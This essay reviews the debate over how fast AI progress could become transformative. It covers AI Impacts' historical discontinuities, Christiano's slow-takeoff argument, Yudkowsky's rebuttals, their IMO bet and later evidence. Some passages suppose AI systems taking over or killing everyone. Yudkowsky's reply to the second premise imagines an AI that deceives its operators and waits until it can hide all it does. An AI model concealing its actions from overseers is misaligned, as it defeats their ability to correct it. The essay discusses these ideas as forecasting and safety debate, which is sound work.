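AI Impacts finished a much larger search in April 2020. The researchers collected possible jumps from their own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, found historical data for each, and extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made a hundred years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump "large" if it exceeded a hundred years and "robust" if, in their judgement, it clearly broke from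 the trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends, although Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the number as both 37 and 38. The investigation found 63 events that put some measure more than ten years ahead of its trend. Ten of these were both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
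| The steamship Great Eastern | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
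| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump, and such jumps accounted for about 14 percent of progress in an average trend. They also tended to begin periods of faster growth. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change came with a jump. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of more than ten years' progress.

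The 1919 flight was a jump that came from steady progress. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, a speed that ocean liners reached in 1909. It would have been only six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes gained speed and range together for the next sixteen years, but their speed did not count towards the Atlantic record until one could fly the whole distance. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

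A similar jump could happen with AI. In 2018 AI Impacts considered the argument that a machine can't replace a worker until it reaches a minimum level in every skill the job needs, by which time it will be far better than people at some of them. It replied that people can usually combine a partly capable machine with human help, so the benefits arrive earlier. That is often true, but a passenger who flew halfway across the Atlantic and took a ship the rest of the way would have lost much of the speed. The size of the jump depends on how useful an incomplete version is. People could also have predicted the jump in the Atlantic record if they had tracked the range of aeroplanes as well.

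### What the nuclear case depends on

Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps in the search. Over roughly a thousand years, the most powerful explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT by weight. In 1945 the figure reached about 4,500. As an illustration, if the earlier progress was exponential, power doubled about every 500 years, and the jump of about 11.1 doublings equals about 5,600 years of progress at that rate. If the earlier progress was linear, power rose by 0.0015 a year, and the same jump equals about 3 million years of progress.

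AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts nuclear weapons about 7,000 years ahead of an exponential trend based on its full data, and more than 3,000 years ahead of its alternative trends. This is a jump on any of these trends, but its size in years depends heavily on which one is used. For the Great Eastern, the choice of trend also determines whether the ship counts as a jump. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the steeper curve that naval ships had been following.

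Whether progress looks sudden depends partly on what is measured. AI Impacts estimated that the nuclear bombs of 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT they could replace, excluding most of the cost of the Manhattan Project. TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920 (both figures are in 2014 dollars), so nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper as explosives. The comparison is rough, since it sets whole nuclear bombs against only the explosive material of conventional ones, but it is consistent with the gun argument that value for money changes more smoothly than technical performance.

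Christiano thought that looking at price alone left something out. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* he estimated that by 1950 they were about ten times cheaper than firebombing for the same number of deaths, and that a four-year lead would have been a decisive strategic advantage. He thought the case for a jump was much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology, because physics allows only a few kinds of stored energy and there is a huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Commenters replied that the United States did have a four-year lead, from July 1945 to August 1949, and did not use it to dominate the Soviet Union. It had few bombs and slow aircraft to carry them. One added that this makes the bomb a poor guide to AI, because people can copy software as soon as it is written.

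Grace (2015) explained in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky, in his nuclear analogy, was comparing AI improving itself to the moment when a pile of uranium goes from almost inert to highly reactive. That jump is separate from the bomb's jump in power by weight, which comes from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, so an AI project could have one without the other.

### From past technologies to AGI

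AI Impacts chose trends that people already suspected of containing jumps, so its 32 percent is closer to an upper limit than to an average. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 percent of the technologies. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, so he estimated that about 10 percent of technologies have a large and robust jump at some point. His sample is better, but he relied mostly on encyclopedia articles and his own judgement.

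For AI he raised the estimate to 30 percent, with a 2 percent chance each year if AI is a field that has such jumps. He admitted that he had no principled method for the adjustment. Those figures imply a 5 to 6 percent chance of a jump in any particular ten years, including the ten in which AGI arrives. A reader similarly replied that a 24 percent chance of a big jump somewhere in a field's history is compatible with a 5 percent chance of one near the human level. The reader added that the arguments, ignoring the chance that they were mistaken, supported a figure well below 5 percent. One of them was that researchers had worked on AI for sixty years and had probably already found many of the easy improvements.

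Another objection was that these studies measure the wrong thing. A specialist may see a smooth line on a graph while everyone else is taken by surprise. One commenter asked whether progress in large ships looked continuous to the Aztecs. Measuring jumps in years also hides very large jumps in a fast-moving field. In a discussion of Sempere's estimate, a reader imagined a secret project spending $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. The secret project would be ten thousand times as large, but at the rate AI computing was then growing, it would be slightly less than four years ahead, too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump.

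The historical record is a good reason not to assume a jump at AGI, but it is weak evidence about a technology that might take over its own research. Sempere noted that his rates might apply only while humans do the research. The reader who replied with the 5 percent figure thought the main disagreement with Yudkowsky was over whether general intelligence differs from what neural networks already do as much as nuclear energy differs from chemical energy.

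## Would AI transform the world before AGI arrived?

In *Takeoff speeds*, published on 24 February, Christiano (2018) argued that weaker AI would already have transformed the world by the time anyone built AGI. He thought the jump to nuclear weapons was unusual and expected AI to develop more like other technologies. Grace noted that Christiano and AI Impacts had reached much the same idea at the same time.

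### What "slow" meant

Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. One reader noticed that if the two intervals could overlap, almost any takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles also falls inside a four-year period in which it doubles.

Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has ever had. Output that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. To double in eight years, it has to grow by 9 percent a year, in four years by 19 percent, and in one year by 100 percent. Uneven growth can also double output in four years, for example at rates of 5, 10, 20 and 45 percent in successive years.

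He stressed that a slow takeoff would also bring larger effects sooner. In a fast takeoff, the world looks much as it did in 2018 until someone builds AGI, and growth then jumps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between. In a slow takeoff, AI is already upending the economy before AGI exists. Governments would have warning and researchers could try out safety methods, but both would have only a few years.

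Christiano still expected an intelligence explosion, with months, not years, between AI that is better than humans at everything and the "singularity", when progress becomes too fast for people to follow. In his view, economic growth already feeds on itself, because output pays for better technology and better technology raises output. The result is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If successive doublings take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, output doubles once in the first 16 years and four more times in the next 15, without a break in the trend.

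### The two premises

His first premise was that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. His second was that this worse AGI would have almost as much effect on economic growth and military power as the better one.

Yudkowsky did not answer in detail until 14 September 2021, when he went through the essay section by section in a chat later published on the EA Forum. He was willing to grant the first premise in some sense, but said the second did not follow from it. He argued that an invention's predecessor can contain 95 percent of the ideas and have far less than 10 percent of the effect. He knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The same could happen with an AI that wants to deceive its operators, which would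 wait while it could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing and might act once it could hide everything.

Bitcoin is an exception to the second premise, but one example doesn't establish how common exceptions are. Most of the essay is about whether AGI would be one.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano thought human evolution was the best argument for a fast takeoff. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but chimpanzees have no science and very little technology. If tripling the size of a brain and adjusting it slightly made that much difference, a modest improvement to an AI might too.

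He replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. A process tends to make steady progress on what it optimises, but progress on everything else can be abrupt. AI developers will optimise for usefulness, so an AI at the chimpanzee's level would be nothing like a chimpanzee. He thought such an AI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in 2018.

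Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless because their intelligence isn't general. Evolution selected early humans for chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the brains it produced could also design nuclear reactors. Since natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, a small change in design must be able to produce a huge range of new abilities. He thought Christiano had given a reason AI might develop differently, then treated smooth progress as the default without arguing for it.

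Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had made a related criticism in 2020. If simple changes could have made chimpanzees far more capable, then evolution had gone a long time without producing them, and AI researchers might overlook simple changes too. Designers can want a system to be useful without knowing which change would make it so. This is a gap in Christiano's reply, but the development of language models partly fills it, since developers did find ways to make AI useful to millions of people before it was as general as a person.

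A commenter suggested a stronger version of the argument. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of roughly normal size but was far better at developing technology than an average person, which suggests that small differences in design matter a great deal. Christiano answered that harmful mutations might explain much of the variation among people, and that AI had taken a long time to get from ordinary to expert human play at chess. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* illustrates the point about mutations with a broken rocket car. A mechanic might make the car enormously faster in an afternoon, but only because it already contains almost all the design work that a fast car needs.

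Christiano also tried a comparison that counted against his view. He supposed that going from an average person's intelligence to von Neumann's was about as hard as making a car 50 percent faster, and looked up how long the land speed record had taken to rise by that much. The record rose from 40 to 60 miles per hour in one year, from 60 to 90 in five, and later from 135 to 200 in another five. He admitted that these gains were closer together than he expected, and joked that the analogy no longer seemed very good.

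### Other arguments for a fast takeoff

AGI might depend on a "secret sauce", a key insight without which nothing works well. Christiano thought such cases were historically uncommon and asked for examples. One reader suggested algorithms that solve typical cases of a whole class of problems a hundred times faster. Christiano didn't know of any with a large economic effect, and said that even one would change his view a little. Yudkowsky later offered nuclear fission, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 as examples. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a good example of one laboratory surprising a whole field, but as Yudkowsky said, it had not yet had much effect outside science.

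Another possibility is a universality threshold, above which a mind can go on learning until it can do almost anything. Christiano expected developers to cross it early. He reasoned that if universality is so valuable, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it, so the first universal AIs will be weak. Yudkowsky found this plausible but objected that Christiano's argument lacked a necessary step, namely that such a system would then spend years transforming the economy before anyone scaled it up into something far more dangerous.

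Some people expect understanding to "click", so that an AI goes from understanding little to understanding nearly everything. Christiano said he didn't yet understand this argument. Yudkowsky explained it as another version of the argument from evolution, in which skills learned for a few tasks turn out to work for many others. He added that many abilities had seemed to click at once between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

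Weaker AI might also not be widely adopted by the time AGI arrived, because businesses take years to reorganise around a new tool, whereas an AGI could do the reorganising itself. Christiano replied that AI of intermediate ability would take an intermediate time to deploy. Yudkowsky thought that most of the delay came from regulation and bureaucracy, which better AI would not remove. For instance, perfect machine translation would leave most legal barriers to trade and migration in place.

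Christiano argued that AI would be mediocre at recursive self-improvement before it was great at it. By the time an AI could decide to design better chips for itself, people would already be using less general systems to design chips. Yudkowsky replied with his old comparison to a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If a pile starts with a million neutrons and each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, about 45 are left after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, there are about 22 billion. A tiny, continuous change in the factor makes an enormous difference, so Christiano's claim about the order of events can be true even if the mediocre stage lasts only a month.

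The last argument is that a large model may be of little use until its training is finished, so a powerful one could appear all at once. Christiano answered that somebody else would have trained a slightly worse one earlier. He argued that if a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much to train one that could transform the world, and made huge profits in those six months. Yudkowsky said this assumed that the kind of thresholds they were debating did not exist. He agreed that a precursor might make money, perhaps as a superhuman translator, but doubted that it would double the world economy.

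### How LessWrong readers responded

Qiaochu Yuan restated the essay's claim in terms of trade-offs, and Christiano confirmed that the summary was accurate. Developers can usually improve one quality of an AI, such as its speed, by giving up some of another, such as its generality. The best available combinations form a boundary, which Christiano expected to move outwards gradually.

Raymond Arnold, one of the people who ran the forum, drew a graph with two curves of AI's effect on the world. The "slow" curve rises earlier, and the "fast" one stays flat for longer before shooting up. Several readers said the graph had changed how they thought about the question, although one complained that its vertical axis had no units. Yudkowsky's 2021 comments include a better objection, which is that presenting the two views this way puts superintelligence at the same date in both, but people who expect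 a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later. Measured from today, their view may imply that AI's big effects come later too.

Other readers disliked the word "slow". It made one of them think of science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. On that scale, Christiano was describing a moderate takeoff.

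One commenter argued that superintelligence might arrive before a four-year doubling finished. If AI multiplied growth tenfold and research on AI grew at least as much, four years would bring as much research as forty ordinary years. That might roughly equal all previous AI research and could be enough to produce superintelligence. Christiano thought doubling the total investment in AGI was quite unlikely to be enough.

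Christiano's essay made one reader more confident in gradual progress, because of its section on chimpanzees, but made Zvi Mowshowitz less confident. Mowshowitz already knew Christiano's position and had expected a careful defence of it to be more convincing than this one was. Christiano replied that people who know his views should move away from them about half the time when they hear his arguments.

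MIRI's researchers published no full rebuttal for more than three years. Bensinger explained in 2019 that they had been short of time and still disagreed. He had earlier passed on a clarification from Nate Soares, who led MIRI. Soares expected the big gains to come from new designs that improve much more steeply than existing ones, just as Google's search engine improved very steeply between not working and working a little. He did not think the main question was whether a single AI would learn in leaps. Christiano expected more of the gains to come from continued improvement of existing systems.

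### The trouble with measuring output

At the end of 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting, argued that world output was a poor measure of takeoff. He was more concerned with the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to change how AI turns out, and he thought it would probably come before economic growth sped up. He wanted people to ask instead whether small AI disasters would give warning of larger ones, and whether AI tools could help with alignment research before dangerous systems arrived.

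Yudkowsky went further and expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AGI killed everyone within seconds. He argued that governments could already raise output enormously by opening their borders and allowing more housing, but choose not to. He thought the rules that stop people from building houses would also stop AIs from building them.

Output is a useful measure because economists already track it and neither side can easily redefine it afterwards. But output could grow slowly either because AI is still weak or because it is powerful and nobody is allowed to use it, and a definition based on output doesn't distinguish between the two.

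### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano was never certain of a slow takeoff. During the 2021 discussions he gave about a 30 percent chance that world output would double in one year without first doubling over four years, and 10 to 20 percent to the more abrupt kind of future Yudkowsky imagined. Astral Codex Ten therefore described him as holding the "gradualist torch" only in a relative sense.

He also offered to bet with Yudkowsky on almost anything in science or technology. They had trouble finding a question because both would forecast the next few years by extending existing trends, although Yudkowsky expected business as usual until a sudden end and Christiano expected smooth growth. In November 2021 they found a disagreement, over whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for high-school students, by the end of 2025.

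*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the final odds that an AI would win gold as 8 percent for Christiano and 16 percent for Yudkowsky. Christiano had started below 4 percent and raised his figure after checking old problems and medal thresholds. Under his scoring, a gold would count as one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, since Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability (16/8). If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit (92/84).

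In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

Christiano had said in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. That increase looks too large given his caveats. He had no trend in theorem proving to extend, and the field had attracted little investment, whereas his argument for smooth progress was about crowded, well-funded fields. He had also said during the discussion that a gold medal might come well before any massive economic effect.

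The result was a smaller leap than the headlines suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved a fairly hard problem from the United States olympiad by May. The new systems also failed to solve the hardest of the six Olympiad problems, and Christiano had given AI only a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but it was mostly about how soon AI would be good at mathematics.

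### The evidence by late 2026

World output is still growing at roughly 3 percent a year, far below the 19 percent needed to double steadily in four years. This doesn't rule out a slow takeoff, because most of the growth could come in the last two of the four years.

The change is easier to see inside AI companies, which now use their own models to write code and help with research. Christiano predicted this stage, in which AI is useful for improving AI but not yet great at it. Yudkowsky's reactor analogy has a similar stage, since a pile just below the critical point also multiplies the neutrons fed into it. The effect on the wider economy that Christiano predicted has not yet appeared. Kokotajlo warned that AI could become very important before economic output showed it, and this seems more plausible now than it did in 2020.

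People draw opposite conclusions from the same record. The online commentator Teortaxes wrote that the world was already in the early stages of Christiano's slow takeoff. A forecaster thought recent progress made a fast takeoff more likely by the same definition, because if superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker AI has too little time to spread through the economy and double its output first. A third view on LessWrong is that takeoff hasn't started, because no such doubling has happened, so there is little evidence yet about how fast it will be. This third view is the most careful reading of the economic data, but the forecaster is right that shorter timelines make Christiano's condition harder to meet.

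Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about how AGI might work, revived the case for a sudden takeoff in his 2025 series "Foom and Doom". He expects superintelligence to come from a fairly simple learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, rather than from language models, and he thinks a small group could discover it. He guessed that once this approach produced anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take no more than thirty person-years of further research. If he is right, the gradual improvement of language models is almost no evidence about how takeoff will go.

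One critic of this scenario replied that researchers could move to a new approach gradually, for instance by using language models as parts of the new systems. The critic added that a worse version of the new AI would come before the full one, which is Christiano's first premise. Others doubt that any AI could become superhuman at everything inside a data centre, because it would first need slow and expensive practice on real problems. If they are right, AI will have to spread through the economy to improve, and output should rise along the way. Byrnes predicts that the crucial approach will look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous, so his view is harder to check in advance.
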